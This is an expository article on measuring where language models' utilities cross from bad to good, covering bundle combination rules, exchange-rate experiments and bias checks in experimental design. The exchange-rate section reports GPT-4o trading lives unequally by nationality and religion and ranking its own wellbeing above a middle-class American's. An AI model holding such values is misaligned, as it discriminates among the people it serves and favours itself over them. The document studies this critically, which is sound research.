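One rule with diminishing returns values a bundle by converting each signed utility u to an amount, sign(u)|u|^(1/γ), adding the amounts, and converting the total back to a utility. For positive utilities and γ = 1/2, the rule squares the utilities, adds them and takes the square root. Two goods worth 1.5 and 0.7 have amounts of 2.25 and 0.49, so together they are worth √2.74, or about 1.66, compared with 2.2 under addition.

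When the good worth 1.5 is paired with a bad worth −0.5, the amounts are 2.25 and −0.25, which sum to 2, so the bundle is worth about 1.41. The bad lowers the value by only 0.09, rather than the 0.5 it would take away under addition. A good and a bad of equal size cancel exactly. If they nearly cancel, the rule exaggerates the difference. For example, 1.0 and −0.9 combine to about 0.44, while addition would give 0.1. Researchers can test for this exaggeration directly, and a model that doesn't show it isn't following the power rule.

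An option at the zero point z has an amount of 0, so adding it to any bundle still leaves the bundle's utility unchanged. With γ = 1/2, the rule also gives the correct zero point of 0 in the earlier square-root example, where the additive formula gave 1.39.

For a bundle of two equally good options, written AA, the rule reduces to

m_AA = z + 2^γ (m_A − z)

For equal pairs, this is the linear rule with β = 2^(γ − 1), so they can't show which of the two rules is right, although they give the same z under both. As γ approaches 0, β approaches 1/2 and equal pairs lose all information about z. Unequal pairs still provide some, because each bundle then takes the utility of whichever part is farther from the zero point. If A is at 1.0, C at −1.0 and their bundle at 1.0, the zero point must be below 0.

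Good and bad options may need different exponents. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) fitted separate exponents for gains and losses to language models' choices about money. For gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, the exponent for gains was lower than the exponent for losses by 0.019 in one condition and 0.077 in another. A shared γ is therefore a reasonable first guess, at least for this model's choices about money. The study could not estimate the difference when a model's choices were at least 98% accurate, because nearly deterministic choices contain too little information about the curve.

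Such fits usually assume the location of the bend. With money, the natural choice is the point of no gain and no loss. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) proposes a way to elicit utilities that curve in opposite directions for gains and losses. It assumes that the bend is at 0 but notes that in practice the bend may be unknown or may move, in which case one would have to locate it with pairwise comparisons before using the method. Fitting a power rule to bundles requires estimating the bend and the exponent together.

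A fit should also allow γ above 1 in the power rule, which corresponds to one more unit of something mattering more at the high end of a scale than at the low end. Schley, de Langhe and Long (2020) show that this can happen for people.

### The logarithmic rule

Mazeika and colleagues use logarithms for growing quantities of a single good, such as numbers of people, and the same curve can serve for bundles. For good options, let

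u = κ ln(1 + x)

where amounts x add across options and κ sets how quickly returns diminish. Inverting this gives x = e^(u/κ) − 1. Two equally good options have a total amount of 2e^(u/κ) − 2, so their bundle has the signed utility

u_AA = κ ln(2e^(u/κ) − 1) = u + κ ln(2 − e^(−u/κ))

Replacing u with m_A − z gives the gain from the second option:

m_AA − m_A = κ ln(2 − e^(−(m_A − z)/κ))

For a barely good option, the exponential is close to 1 and the gain is close to u, as under addition. For a very good option, the exponential is close to 0 and the gain levels off at κ ln 2, about 0.69κ, regardless of where the zero point is.

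The table uses the signed utilities on the *AI Wellbeing* site to illustrate how fast the information disappears. It treats three of the site's categories of conversation as single options and sets κ to 1, a value chosen only for the example.

| Category on the *AI Wellbeing* site | Signed utility | Gain from a second, equally good option | Drop in that gain if z were 0.1 higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
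| Legal and compliance tasks | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.086 |
| Coding and debugging | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.035 |
| Positive personal reflection | 2.30 | 0.64 | 0.006 |

A pair of legal tasks would be about 15 times as sensitive to the zero point as a pair of personal reflections. Under the linear rule, the two pairs would be equally sensitive, because moving z changes every bundle's predicted utility by the same amount.

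Solving for z shows the same problem from the other side:

z = m_A + κ ln(2 − e^((m_AA − m_A)/κ))

With κ = 1, a gain of 0.40 puts the zero point 0.68 below A, a gain of 0.66 puts it 2.73 below, and a gain of 0.68 puts it 3.65 below. A change of 0.02 in the bundle's fitted utility can therefore move z by almost one unit near the plateau. If the gain is above 0.69, no zero point fits.

When every option is strongly good, the 1 inside the logarithm becomes negligible and the bundle's utility is approximately κ ln(e^(m_A/κ) + e^(m_B/κ)). This expression doesn't contain z, and adding a constant to both parts adds the same constant to the bundle, as with averaging. Strongly good pairs are still useful for estimating κ, because their gain is κ ln 2, and mildly good pairs can then be used to locate z.

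Bad options again need a signed version of the formula, u = sign(x) κ ln(1 + |x|). With the unsigned version, each additional bad option lowers the bundle's utility by more than the last, and a bundle of two equally bad options has no defined utility once each option's utility is below −0.69κ.

### The saturating rule

A logarithm slows down but never stops. Perhaps a model's enjoyment, or its estimate of how good the world can get, has a ceiling. A bounded rule for good options is

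u = L(1 − e^(−x))

where L is the distance from the zero point to the ceiling. Each option then removes a fixed proportion of whatever distance to the ceiling is left. If A alone covers half the distance and B alone covers a third, the bundle leaves 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 and so covers two thirds. In signed utilities,

u_AB = u_A + u_B − u_A u_B / L

If T = z + L is the ceiling's position on the fitted scale, rearranging gives

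z = T − (T − m_A)(T − m_B)/(T − m_AB)

For example, let T = 2.5, m_A = 1.0, m_B = 0.5 and m_AB = 1.5. Then z = 2.5 − (1.5 × 2.0)/1.0 = −0.5.

Very good options can be used to estimate where the ceiling is, but not how far below it the zero point lies. Two options at 2.4 make a bundle at 2.4967 if z is −0.5 and at 2.4975 if z is −1.5, a difference too small to detect with any realistic number of forced choices. The difference is much larger for two options at 0, which make a bundle at 0.42 if z is −0.5 and at 0.94 if z is −1.5. For bad options, the rule needs a floor, which may be closer to the zero point than the ceiling is or farther from it.

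### Telling the rules apart

The last example uses the same bundle, A and B together, and the same zero point, z = −0.5, as the first bundle in the linear example. All four rules can give this bundle a signed utility of 2.0, with β = 0.8, γ = 0.66, κ = 1.78 or L = 3. The rules give different values for other bundles, shown here as signed utilities. For the bad option, these values use the mirrored versions of the curved rules.

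| Parts of the bundle | Linear | Power | Logarithmic | Saturating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 and 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 and 0.2 | 1.36 | 1.55 | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 4.00 | 3.96 | 3.50 | 2.92 |

Pairing a strong good with a weak one distinguishes the linear rule from the curved ones, which stay within 0.05 of each other. Distinguishing the curved rules from each other requires pairing two strong goods, but these bundles give the least information about z under the logarithmic and saturating rules.

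*Mind the Tail* (2026) compares the same four shapes for choosing which examples to train an image classifier on. With half the data selected from a set of bird images, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 61.2% with a linear utility, 77.3% with a power function, and 79.1% with either a logarithm or a bounded exponential. There too, using a curve instead of a straight line mattered much more than the choice of curve, though a classifier's accuracy is not evidence about a language model's preferences.

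The exact shape of the rule can greatly affect the estimated zero point. Suppose a model follows the saturating rule with L = 3 and z = −0.5, and researchers fit the linear rule to two of its bundles: the pair worth 1.5 and 1.0, and the pair worth 2.5 each. The fit gives a slope of 0.37 and a z of 3.56. This z is higher than the utility of every option and both bundles, so the researchers would conclude that the model considers all of them bad. A few pairs of mild or bad options would reveal the mistake, because the points would no longer lie on a line.

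| Rule | Parameters besides z | Shape | Bundles needed | When z can't be found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | β | Straight line in the sum of the parts | Pairs with clearly different sums | β = 1/2 |
| Averaging | None | Linear with β = 1/2 | None would suffice | Always |
| Power | γ | Bends everywhere, no ceiling | Equal pairs at two or more levels, plus unequal pairs to test the shape | γ close to 0 and only equal pairs |
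| Logarithmic | κ | Nearly additive close to z, then ever slower growth | Strong pairs for κ and mild pairs for z | Only strongly good or only strongly bad options |
| Saturating | L, and a separate floor if needed | Levels off at z + L | Strong pairs for the ceiling and mild pairs for z | All options close to the ceiling or floor |

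## Utilities over quantities of one good

"Twenty people are saved" can be treated as a bundle of twenty identical options. Such bundles are easy to write, because only the number changes, and they can be far larger than pairs or triples. They also make the combination rules easy to test. If utilities add, N identical options have a fitted utility of z + N(m₁ − z), which is linear in N, where m₁ is the fitted utility of one option. If the model averages the options' utilities, the bundle's utility doesn't change with N, and if returns diminish, the curve flattens as N grows.

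### The exchange-rate experiment

Mazeika and colleagues used quantities to work out how much of one good a model would exchange for another. They wrote an option for each combination of a good and a quantity. In one experiment, the options are outcomes in which some number of people of a given nationality or religion are saved from terminal illness. In another, a particular individual gains some number of quality-adjusted life years, a measure that counts a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as less. The individuals include Malala Yousafzai, Vladimir Putin, "a middle-class American" and "You".

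The paper lists 33 chat models for most of its experiments, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. The exchange rates in its figures are GPT-4o's.

The fit has two stages. First, the researchers fit the Thurstonian model as usual, so every option gets its own mean and variance, and nothing forces 20 lives to be worth more than 10. Then they fit a curve to the means for each good X:

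U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Since ln(1) = 0, b is the fitted utility of one unit. The slope a sets how fast utility grows, with each doubling of N adding a × ln(2), or about 0.69a, whether N goes from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 1,000.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the log curve fits GPT-4o's utilities over life years very closely, for quantities from a tenth of a year to ten years. They drop a good from the exchange rates if the curve's mean squared error is above 0.05, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22. If a is 0.4, an error of 0.22 in utility is equivalent to multiplying or dividing the quantity by about 1.75. Goods whose utility hardly changes with N pass the threshold easily, because a nearly flat line is close to all their points. The threshold also removes any good whose utilities are far from a log curve, so the published rates don't show how common such goods are.

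The researchers found the log shape without assuming it in the first stage. A reader on LessWrong, an online forum, reran the experiment and suggested building the log curve into that stage, because the free fit sometimes put obvious pairs in the wrong order, such as $600,000 above $800,000. The paper's first author replied that the free utilities didn't have to follow a log curve, and that fitting them freely let the researchers check whether they did. The first author attributed the misordered pairs to noise between close options, and added that the sums of money often fall into the right order when the model answers every possible pair. The reply is right on the main point, since the first stage gets information about N only through the model's answers.

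A close fit to the log curve m_N = a ln N + b is evidence against both averaging and addition. Under averaging, a would be zero. Under addition, joining two groups of N people puts the zero point at z = 2m_N − m_2N, which equals m_N − a ln 2 on the log curve. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, this gives 0.02 for N = 1, 0.94 for N = 10 and 1.86 for N = 100. Since there is only one zero point, addition must be the wrong rule for these goods. It could still be roughly right for two different goods, such as a mug and a kayak, because a number inside one sentence may not affect a model in the same way as two different events joined by "and".

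### Exchange rates from two curves

An exchange rate comes from finding quantities of two goods with the same utility. For goods X and Y, that means

a_X ln(N_X) + b_X = a_Y ln(N_Y) + b_Y

If both curves have the same slope a, this simplifies to

N_Y / N_X = e^((b_X − b_Y)/a)

The zero point doesn't affect exchange rates, because using signed utilities would subtract the same z from both sides of the equation. The unit of the scale also cancels, so an interval scale is enough to calculate exchange rates, as long as researchers have a utility curve for each good.

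If the slopes differ, the exchange rate between the goods depends on the quantity. With slopes of 0.4 for X and 0.5 for Y and equal b's, one unit of X is worth one unit of Y, but 100 units of X are worth only about 40 of Y. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions into a single rate for each pair of goods, which summarizes rates that can vary with quantity.

They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives from the United States for 1 from Japan, and roughly 10 Christian lives for 1 atheist life. In the figure, the countries from most to least valued are Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. GPT-4o also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

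Because rates are exponential in utility, moderate utility gaps produce large ratios. If a is 0.4, a gap of only 0.92 between the two b's gives a tenfold rate, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3. The ratios grow much larger when the curve is flatter (smaller a). One rate in the figure for individuals is labeled 6.4 × 10²¹, although the life years on offer differed by a factor of only about a hundred. A utility gap of 2 and a slope of 0.04 would produce a number of that size. Such a rate mostly shows that more life years for that individual hardly changed the model's choices.

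Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* applied a similar method to newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. All of the models preferred saving women to saving men, but by very different margins. One woman was worth about 1.5 men for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.35 men for GPT-5 Mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 also ranked "undocumented immigrants" first among the immigration categories and "illegal aliens" second from last, though both terms refer to much the same people. So at least some of these rates depend on the connotations of a phrase as well as on who is saved. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates may be quite different for 2026 models.

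### Where a curve meets the zero point

An exchange rate would look the same if the model considered both goods bad. Knowing z lets us work out the quantity N₀ at which a good's curve crosses from bad to good. Setting a ln(N₀) + b equal to z gives

N₀ = exp((z − b)/a)

Let a = 0.4 and z = −0.5. If b = 0.3, then N₀ = e^(−2), or about 0.14. This is harmless because every whole number of people has a positive signed utility. If b = −0.9, then N₀ = e, or about 2.7, and saving one or two people would be worse than saving no one.

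The second result is suspicious because the curve still rises. The model prefers two rescues to one, which means it treats an added rescue as good. If one rescue still comes out as bad, the estimate of z may be too high, the log curve may not hold for small quantities, or the wording of the option may include something bad besides the rescue.

N₀ is therefore a useful check on any estimated zero point, including one from bundles of unrelated options. If the model surely prefers more of a good to less, N₀ should be below the smallest quantity on offer. When that quantity is 1, this means z < b. With several such goods, z should be below the smallest of their b's. For something bad, such as a number of deaths, the slope is negative and the condition becomes z > b, because an N₀ above 1 would give a single death positive utility.

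The standardised origin would be a poor choice of z by this test. Mazeika and colleagues plot GPT-4o's utilities for life years on an axis from −2 to 2, even though every option in the plot gives someone extra healthy life. Treating 0 on that axis as the zero point would classify some of those gains as bad.

The value of N₀ is less reliable than the check. An error of 0.2 in z multiplies N₀ by about 1.65 if a is 0.4, and by about 7.4 if a is 0.1. Counting life years in months lowers b by a ln 12 and multiplies N₀ by 12, so N₀ still represents the same length of time.

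### Saving nobody

A log curve can't describe N = 0, because ln(N) falls without limit as N approaches 0. No model's choices could reveal an infinitely bad option, and "nobody is saved" should be close to neutral if nothing else has changed. Any curve of the form a ln(N) + b with a > 0 crosses the zero point at some quantity N₀, but this crossing is meaningful only if the curve is still accurate there.

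Replacing ln(N) with ln(1 + N) removes the problem at 0. The curve a ln(1 + N) + b equals b when N is 0, so b becomes an estimate of z if saving nobody is neutral. But the 1 is one unit of whatever the researchers count. One year gives ln(2) and twelve months give ln(13), so the choice between years and months now changes the curve's shape.

The logarithmic combination rule suggests a better version. Suppose each rescue contributes an amount x₁, so that N rescues have a signed utility of a ln(1 + N x₁). For large N, this is close to a ln(N) + a ln(x₁), so the log curve that fits large quantities has b = z + a ln(x₁). Putting this into the formula for N₀ gives N₀ = 1/x₁. The full curve is then

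m_N = z + a ln(1 + N/N₀)

Under this rule, saving fewer than N₀ people is still good. N₀ is only the quantity around which the curve stops being logarithmic. The table compares signed utilities for the two examples above, using the corrected curve for the example that needed it.

| People saved | Log curve, b = 0.3 | Log curve, b = −0.9 | Corrected curve, N₀ = 2.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | undefined | undefined | 0 |
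| 1 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1.08 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.64 | 1.44 | 1.45 |

The last two columns differ by 0.53 for one person but by only 0.01 for a hundred. An experiment that used only large numbers of people could not distinguish the two curves, so z would remain undetermined.

With small quantities, the corrected curve lets us estimate z from a single good, because the utilities level off towards z as N falls. This works only if N₀ isn't far below the smallest quantity. In the harmless example, N₀ is 0.14, so the corrected curve is only 0.05 above the log curve at one person, which is too little to measure. Life years are more useful than lives here because they can be divided. If GPT-4o's utilities follow a log curve down to a tenth of a year, then under this rule the bend must be well below five weeks of healthy life,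 and we would need even shorter periods to find it.

### News or alternatives

All of this assumes that the model takes "N people are saved" to mean that N people are rescued and nothing more. The LessWrong reader who reran the experiment doubted this. The prompt asks about "observations about the state of the world", so a model could interpret the options as two pieces of news it might hear, both of which could be true.

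The reader noticed the problem when GPT-4o-mini had a 68% probability of choosing $30 over saving someone's life. Its explanation was that the money was a tangible benefit, and it didn't mention that the person would die as a result. The 68% figure is unreliable, since the first author got a probability above 95% for saving the life, and the reader's later runs ranged from about 60% for the money to about 90% for the life.

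The rewording experiment is stronger evidence. The reader added to each option what would happen to the other one's beneficiary, so the choice was between receiving $0 while the person is saved and receiving $30 while the person dies. GPT-4o-mini then saved the life with a probability above 99.9%, whichever letter it had, and the utility of money fell relative to that of lives in general. GPT-4o's exchange rates also moved much closer to 1:

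| Value of one life | Original wording, rerun | Reworded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nigeria (Japan = 1) | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| United States (Japan = 1) | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim (atheist = 1) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christian (atheist = 1) | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The groups stayed in the same order, but the differences between them mostly disappeared. Even with the original wording, the rerun gave about 6 American lives per Japanese life, compared with roughly 10 in the paper.

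The reworded options are bundles, which suggests why the rates changed. Let s be the signed utility of a person being saved and d that of the same person dying. Under the original wording, the model compares s_A with s_B. If signed utilities add, under the new wording it compares s_A + d_B with s_B + d_A, and chooses to save A if s_A − d_A is greater than s_B − d_B. So the original wording measures how far a rescue is above the reference point, while the new wording measures the difference in utility between being saved and dying.

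As an invented example, suppose a model assumes that most American patients get good treatment. It might then assign a utility of 0.1 to an American patient's rescue and −0.9 to their death, compared with 0.6 and −0.4 for a Nigerian patient. The original wording would strongly favour the Nigerian patient, but the new wording would produce a tie because the difference between rescue and death is 1.0 for both. Different expectations about the two countries could therefore produce unequal rates even when the same amount is at stake for each patient.

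The first author replied that the news format was deliberate. The researchers wanted models to evaluate each option relative to an assumed baseline, and had not designed the options to exclude each other. The first author said that a prompt stating that they do exclude each other describes different states of the world, so the utilities should be expected to differ. The first author also argued that sums of money ranked near the bottom anyway, and that a version of the prompt about people "who would otherwise die" makes the exclusion clear and gives similar results. The reader answered that the published code appeared to use the version without that phrase for the country figure.

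This defends the utilities as measurements, but it weakens the claim that GPT-4o values some lives less than others, because if each utility is relative to a baseline, the rates depend on the baseline as well as on the lives. The first author accepted that models don't have a single utility function, and mentioned forthcoming results in which letting models reason before answering brought the rates much closer to 1. Another reader objected that a rate from these prompts is weak evidence of what GPT-4o would recommend in a setting such as a cost-benefit analysis for a charity.

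News can also have bad implications. The first reader gave the example that a Nigerian being cured of malaria is good news, but an American being cured of it may be bad news on balance, because it suggests an outbreak where there should be none. The first author thought this didn't apply to the experiment, since people have terminal illnesses everywhere, but the reader was not persuaded.

An implication of this kind would lower an option's utility by about the same amount for any N, which lowers b without changing a. With a = 0.4, a fixed penalty of 0.92 on every option about Americans would produce a tenfold exchange rate even if the model valued every life equally. We can't use exchange rates to distinguish such a penalty from a lower value per life, because both lower only b.

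The zero point can help distinguish these two explanations. If the model values an American life less but still positively, "one American is saved" should be slightly above z, and adding it to an unrelated option should raise that option's utility. If "one American is saved" also implies bad news that outweighs the rescue, it should be below z, and adding it should lower the other option's utility, even though the model would still prefer two rescues to one.

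## Choosing the bundles and fitting the parameters

If the bundles are poorly chosen, z can remain undetermined no matter how many answers the model gives. The design below uses 60 single options and 180 bundles, and one person could run it.

### Options on both sides of zero

Under the linear rule, z is the point where a pair is worth the mean of its parts. Let x be the mean of a pair's two fitted utilities, x̄ the average of x over n pairs, and s the typical scatter of the bundles around the fitted line. The standard error of z is then roughly

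(s / |2β − 1|) × √(1/n + (x̄ − z)² / Σ(x − x̄)²)

The second term under the root grows with the distance between the average pair and the zero point, z. With 100 pairs, s = 0.2 and β = 0.8, the standard error is 0.03 if the pairs are centred on z, 0.07 if they average 1 above z with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.22 if they average 2 above z with a standard deviation of 0.3. The last two cases also assume that the line stays straight down to z, which is false under all of the curved rules.

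The pool needs about 20 clearly good options, 20 clearly bad ones and 20 near the suspected zero. Conversations can cover this range, as the categories on the *AI Wellbeing* site run from −1.63 to 2.30. Williams lists tedious tasks, abusive users, clerical chores, factual questions and creative collaboration among the material. Text, images and audio should stay in separate pools because Ren and colleagues did not test preferences across them.

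### Pairs, duplicates and larger bundles

Of 120 pairs, 40 could combine two good options, 40 two bad options, and 40 one of each. The good pairs and the bad pairs lie far from each other, so they determine the slope of the line. The mixed pairs lie near the crossing, so they determine where it is. Mixed pairs also reveal unequal weights, because they usually have the widest gaps between their two options, and pairs with wide gaps fall below the line if the model gives the worse option more weight.

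The simplest case is a bundle of duplicates, meaning two options with the same fitted utility m_A. The gain from having both, m_AA − m_A, is positive when the options are good and negative when they are bad. This holds under addition, the linear rule with β above 1/2, and the power, logarithmic and saturating rules. A plot of the gain against m_A therefore crosses zero at z under all of these rules, and is flat only under averaging.

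Duplicates such as "two mugs" complicate the estimate because the second mug is a substitute for the first. Unrelated options with nearly equal utilities are better, and can be found with a small pilot. A few duplicates are still worth including to measure how much substitution reduces a bundle's utility.

Bundles of three and four show how returns diminish. Suppose each option is worth 1 and a pair keeps 0.8 of its parts' total signed utility. A bundle of four would be worth 4 under addition, 2.56 under the power rule and 2.29 if the model averages the options with an initial expectation. Going beyond four is risky because each new option can interact with all the others. A pair has one possible pairwise interaction, a triple has three and a bundle of four has six.

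An algorithm can choose the most informative bundles. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used one to study twelve models' attitudes to risk. The models chose between pairs of investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. For the models with public weights, the algorithm selected 680 pairs from thousands of possible ones, adding at each step the pair that most reduced the joint uncertainty about the parameters. Buchanan and Foster excluded pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation.

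For the linear rule, such an algorithm would pick only the best and worst pairs, since widely separated points determine a line most precisely. That would leave no bundles in the middle to test whether the relationship is linear, so it makes sense to let the algorithm choose perhaps half of the bundles and spread the rest evenly across the range.

### One scale for parts and bundles

Single options and bundles have to share one scale, so they have to be fitted together, and the data has to include comparisons between single options and bundles. Without those comparisons, adding a constant c to every bundle's utility changes no predicted choice but lowers the additive estimate of z by c.

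At least a third of the comparisons should therefore be between a bundle and a single option that isn't part of it. The pool also needs some single options as good as the best bundles and some as bad as the worst, or the bundles at either end will have only other bundles for comparison. Each single option should appear as a one-item list, to match the format of the bundles. Standardisation should use the mean and standard deviation of the single options alone, so that adding bundles doesn't move the scale.

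### The add-one test

A simpler experiment locates the zero point without measuring the distance between a bundle and its parts. The experimenter picks a starting set S of one or more options and asks the model to choose between S and S plus an option i, for about 15 options i ranging from clearly bad to clearly good. The share of answers that favour the larger bundle should rise with m_i. The crossing is the value of m_i where this share passes 50%, below which adding the option no longer helps.

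If utilities add, option i helps exactly when m_i is above z, so the crossing is at z for every S. The three curved rules also give this result, because an option at z leaves any bundle unchanged. If the model averages, option i helps only when it is better than the average of S, so the crossing is at m_S. The linear rule is in between. When S is a single option, the crossing is at

m_i = z + ((1 − β)/β)(m_S − z)

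The table shows the crossings for z = −0.5.

| Utility of S | Addition or a curved rule | Linear rule, β = 0.8 | Averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Plotting the crossing against m_S therefore gives both parameters. The slope r is (1 − β)/β, so β = 1/(1 + r). A slope of 0.25, for example, gives β = 1/1.25 = 0.8. The zero point z is the value of m_S at which the crossing equals m_S. If the slope is 1, the two are equal everywhere and z is undetermined.

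If the model averages options with an initial expectation, adding i to S helps when u_i is above w/(w₀ + w) times u_S, where w₀ is the weight of the expectation and w is the weight of each option. The slope, w/(w₀ + w), doesn't depend on the number of options in S, so a slope that changes with the size of S is evidence against averaging.

A constant crossing is strong evidence because the crossing depends only on which bundle the model prefers. Stretching parts of the utility scale would move the crossing and the zero point together, so the test avoids the error in the earlier square-root example.

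Comparisons between S and S plus i shouldn't go into the main fit without an adjustment. The Thurstonian model treats the two values as independent draws, but both bundles contain S. Suppose the language model evaluates A once and uses that value for both A and the bundle AB. If A and B each have a standard deviation of 0.7 and B is worth 0.5, the language model chooses AB with probability Φ(0.5/0.7), about 76%. A fit that assumes independence uses a denominator of √(0.49 + 0.98) = 1.21 instead of 0.7, so it estimates that B adds 0.87. That estimate has the right sign but is 73% too large, which would make the additive estimate of z too low by 0.37.

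### Complements, substitutes and contradictions

Some pairs of options are worth more together than separately (a kayak and a paddle), and others are worth less (two umbrellas). Under the linear rule, an average interaction of e across all pairs adds e to the intercept and changes z by e/(1 − 2β). If β is 0.8, an average interaction of −0.06 raises z by 0.1.

Pairing options from different topics at random removes most obvious interactions. A small factorial design can detect the rest. Take two options A and A′, two others B and B′, and all four pairs between them. Under the linear rule,

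m_AB − m_A′B − m_AB′ + m_A′B′ = 0

for any β and z. If the result is far from zero for a few sets of options, those options probably interact. If it varies smoothly with how good the options are, a curved rule is more likely. This distinction matters because researchers should remove interacting pairs but keep the pairs that reveal a curve.

Researchers should set the rules for excluding pairs before looking at the fit, because dropping the bundles farthest from the line would make any rule for combining utilities look right. Nebel's remedy of replacing an option with an equally good but unrelated one is a fair check on the remaining pairs.

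Researchers need a separate screen for contradictory options. A model has to answer even if a bundle includes a town both flooding and staying dry, and its answer may depend on which half it ignores. Researchers can ask the model beforehand whether both events could happen, and drop the pair if it answers no. The screen should also catch options that change each other's meaning, for example when one option makes the other's good news a sign of trouble.

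### Length and order

A bundle is longer than its parts, and a model may favour longer text regardless of what it describes. If the extra length of each added item raises utility by a fixed amount l, the crossing in the add-one test moves to z − l. This shift is the same for every S, so a constant crossing doesn't rule out a length bias.

One can measure the effect of length by writing some single options in a short and a long version with the same content and comparing their fitted utilities. This gives an effect per word without assuming that any option is neutral. The number of items may matter too. "You receive a kayak with a paddle" and a list with the kayak and the paddle on separate lines describe the same gift, so any difference in their utilities comes from the format.

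The effect of item order within a bundle can be averaged out. Suppose the first item keeps a share β₁ of its signed utility and the second keeps β₂. If the model sees every pair in both orders, the average follows the linear rule with β = (β₁ + β₂)/2, and the zero point is unaffected. For a bundle of four, four rotations put every item in every place once, so the model doesn't need to see all 24 orders. If the good item were usually listed first, the model would seem to weigh good and bad options differently.

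### Position effects

Mazeika and colleagues ask each question with the two alternatives in both orders and pool the answers. Mazeika explained that when models are indifferent, they choose by position, like a person who has no preference and always says "A". The LessWrong reader who reran the exchange-rate experiment suggested giving the favoured position its own utility and estimating it with the rest. The reader wasn't sure this was a good idea, and later agreed that the argument about indifference made sense.

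The two readings can give quite different distances. Suppose the model prefers X to Y by 1 unit of log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two choice probabilities), and whichever option comes first gains 3 units. The model chooses X 98% of the time when X comes first and 12% of the time when X comes second. The pooled share is 55%, which implies a gap of only 0.2. If the true gap were 4, pooling would give 1.9. So pooling shrinks the small gap to a fifth of its size and the large one to about half, which distorts the distances that bundle formulas need. It doesn't change which option comes out ahead, so it doesn't affect the add-one crossing.

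Buchanan and Foster avoid the distortion by taking the log-odds of the first option in each order and halving the difference. In the example, the log-odds are 1 + 3 = 4 when X comes first and −1 + 3 = 2 when Y comes first, which gives the correct gap of 1. This correction works under both readings, because an indifferent model favours the first position equally in both orders, so its estimated gap is 0.

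They also paired each of 170 portfolios with itself, so that only position could affect the choice. One model, Qwen 3 14B, almost always favoured one label. Its score implies a position effect of roughly 7.6 units of log-odds, as much as 12 percentage points of expected return on the fitted scale. Returns ranged only from 2% to 18%, so an effect that large would have decided many of the choices between different portfolios. But Buchanan and Foster report that position mattered only when the portfolios were identical or nearly so. The effect must therefore shrink as the options become more different, which favours the indifference reading, at least for short descriptions of investments.

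Researchers can check this for their own bundles. Half the *sum* of the two log-odds is the position effect for that comparison. If the effect is the same whether the options are close or far apart in utility, it is a fixed bias. If it disappears when one option is clearly better, it is probably a way of breaking ties.

### Choices that hardly vary

When a model gives the same answer every time, we learn almost nothing about how far apart the two options are in utility. Probabilities of 99.9% and 99.99% will both usually produce 20 identical answers out of 20, but their log-odds differ by 2.3. For models with public weights, one can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly. Buchanan and Foster got exact log-odds this way for seven models, running the model once per question.

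If the probabilities are hidden, a higher sampling temperature can help. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and doubling it halves the log-odds. For a choice with log-odds of 6, all 20 answers would match about 95% of the time at temperature 1, but only 38% at temperature 2. However, a higher temperature also produces more answers other than "A" or "B". Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on such answers even at temperature 1.

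Distances can be unstable even when the log-odds are exact. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, which shouldn't affect the choice between those two. The third portfolio often changed the strength of the preference, and in Gemma 4 the typical change was more than 2 units of log-odds. The models' rankings were much more stable. When estimating zero points, we should therefore trust the add-one crossing more than a formula based on distances, and every question should have exactly two alternatives.

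### Fitting in two stages or one

One of the two ways to fit the parameters is a two-stage fit, like the one behind the exchange rates. The first stage gives each individual option and each bundle its own utility, and the second fits a rule to those utilities. A plot of these utilities can show whether the rule is right, but the second stage treats them as exact even though they are noisy.

A joint fit puts the rule inside the choice model. Under the linear rule, for example, every pair's utility becomes z + β(m_A + m_B − 2z), and the computer searches for the z, β and single-option utilities that make all the observed answers most probable. If k of n answers favour one alternative and the model predicts a probability p, that comparison contributes

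k ln(p) + (n − k) ln(1 − p)

to the total that the computer maximises. Two parameters replace 120 separate pair utilities. Triples and bundles of four can have their own β, but z should be the same for all sizes. Letting z vary with size is a good test, because different values would mean that the rule or the format is wrong.

The joint fit can also include errors that have nothing to do with preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) did this for models playing three games in which individual and group interests conflict. It estimated each model's preferences together with its decision precision, random lapses and tendency to repeat earlier actions. The joint fit predicted held-out choices better than restricted versions did, and better than a benchmark that assumed optimal planning.

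Lapses, where the model answers at random, particularly distort the utilities of bundles. If a model lapses 4% of the time, no share can exceed 98%, and a fit without a lapse term will estimate a gap of 4 units of the Thurstonian denominator as about 2. This compresses the ends of the scale, where the bundles of good options and the bundles of bad options are, and so looks like diminishing returns even if the model's utilities add perfectly. With a lapse rate q, the choice probability p becomes (1 − q)p + q/2, and q can be estimated along with the other parameters. Questions asked in separate sessions have no earlier action to repeat, so a position term replaces the repetition term.

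### The effect of noisy utilities

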